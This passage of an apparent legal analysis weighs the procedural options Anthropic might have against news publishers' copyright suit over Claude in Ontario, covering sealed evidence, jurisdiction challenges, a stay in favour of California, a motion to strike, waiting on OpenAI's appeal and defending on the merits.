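Anthropic could probably get a similar order, but might have to ask for a narrower one because its prospectus has already made some information about its business public. It also rents computers from Google, so it could hardly hide what it does on them from Google, although it might still want to keep the details from OpenAI.

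Sealing the evidence would not stop the publishers from using what they learned from it. If Anthropic's evidence showed that a copy of Claude was in a Toronto data centre, the publishers would have a much stronger case on both jurisdiction and infringement. The OpenAI order covered only the jurisdiction motion, so the company would have to justify secrecy again at each later stage.

The publishers might also face questions about evidence if they file Claude's answers to show that it repeated their articles. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules under which a judge could ask the party offering AI-generated material to identify the system, its training data and the prompts. The publishers can supply the prompts, but only Anthropic knows the training data. A judge should not hold that against the publishers, because they would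 be offering the answers as examples of what Claude produces, and it would not matter whether the answers were accurate.

### Contesting jurisdiction or asking for an American court

To defeat personal jurisdiction, Anthropic would have to show that the publishers have no good arguable case for any link they rely on, or rebut the links they do establish. That would be difficult on the present evidence. The challenge would take about a year, or two years with an appeal.

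If the American parent won its motion, the Ontario case against it would end without a decision on infringement. The publishers might keep a claim against the subsidiary, but it would be worth much less if the subsidiary had only sold subscriptions. They could start again in California, but some claims could be too late. Under Canadian law, a copyright owner generally has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, about the copying. American law also has a three-year limit. Publishers that waited until September 2028 to file there could lose claims over copying they had known about before September 2025. They could protect themselves by filing in California while the Ontario motion was pending, but then both sides would pay for two cases.

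Asking for a stay in favour of a California court would add little time, because the same judge could hear the request in the same motion. Anthropic would have to show that California was clearly more appropriate. If it made only this request, it could focus on witnesses and records and disclose less about its servers. But it would also give up its objection to personal jurisdiction, and the OpenAI result gives it little reason to expect success on convenience.

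A stay would halt the Ontario case without rejecting any of the publishers' claims. The judge could attach conditions, such as a promise from Anthropic not to argue in California that the publishers had sued too late. The publishers would then have to decide whether to pursue their Canadian copyright claims in California or bring American ones instead.

### Striking the claims about copying abroad

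Anthropic could instead ask an Ontario judge to follow the Federal Court's ruling in Clare v. Meta, which struck a claim because the copying and training took place in the United States. It would bring this motion under rule 21.01(1). OpenAI presumably avoided that rule because using it would probably amount to attornment, or accepting the court's jurisdiction. Anthropic would therefore have to give up its objection to personal jurisdiction or wait to use the rule until it had lost that objection.

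A motion to strike avoids sealed evidence and cross-examination because the judge normally considers only what the plaintiff has alleged. But for the same reason, Anthropic can't answer with testimony about Oregon if the publishers allege that it made copies in Canada or don't say where it made them. The publishers could also ask to amend the claim, and Ontario judges usually allow amendments unless they would cause unfair harm.

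The motion might not be much quicker either. The Federal Court struck the Clare claim just over 19 months after the date on the court file, although some of that time may have been unrelated to the motion. If Anthropic lost the motion, it would need permission to appeal to the Divisional Court, a branch of the Superior Court that hears some appeals.

If Anthropic succeeded, the suit would lose the claim over training, which may be its most valuable part. The claims about retrieval, paywalls, website terms and unjust enrichment could continue, so Anthropic would still have a substantial case to defend.

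A ruling in another case may also help Anthropic before it has to choose. Entangled Text reports that Meta made the argument about location in that case in October. If Meta wins, a second court will have accepted the argument, and Anthropic could more easily argue that the training claim has no reasonable chance of success.

### Waiting for the OpenAI case

Anthropic might prefer to wait and see whether OpenAI seeks leave to appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada and whether that court grants it. An application by OpenAI would not extend Anthropic's time to respond, so Anthropic would need the publishers' consent or a judge's order to get more time. It should also state in writing that it still objects to the Ontario court's jurisdiction.

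Anthropic would have to persuade a judge that waiting for the Supreme Court would save enough work to justify the delay. It could argue that a ruling on online business might decide its own motion. The publishers could answer that the Supreme Court refuses most applications and that Anthropic is still using their articles. A sensible compromise might be for the judge to let the parties exchange evidence while they wait, so that the motion could be heard soon after a refusal.

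A decision on leave would probably come in the summer of 2027. If the court granted leave, a hearing and judgment could easily take another year. The wait would not remove any part of the publishers' claim. If the court refused leave, Anthropic would remain bound by the Court of Appeal's ruling.

### Defending on the merits

Anthropic could also accept the Ontario court's authority and file a defence. It would not have to prove anything first, and could avoid a year or two of argument about where to hold the case. It would still face the whole suit but would keep its main defences, including its argument about copying abroad.

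Discovery, when the parties exchange documents and question each other's representatives, would cost more. At present they must produce relevant documents, which could include years of crawler logs and training records. Wilbur reports that a proposed reform would require each side to produce the documents it relies on and those it knows the other side would need. Most parties would also get only about three hours of oral questioning. These limits could hurt the publishers, who know much less about how Anthropic built Claude than Anthropic knows about how they publish news.

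Defending would also make a money judgment easier to enforce in the United States. Under California's recognition statute, a company that voluntarily defended a foreign case on the merits generally can't object later that the foreign court lacked personal jurisdiction over it. If Anthropic contested only jurisdiction and didn't defend the merits, it could try to raise the objection again in California, but it would risk a default judgment in Ontario for the full amount. That would be reckless for a company with paying customers in Toronto and plans for data centres in Canada.
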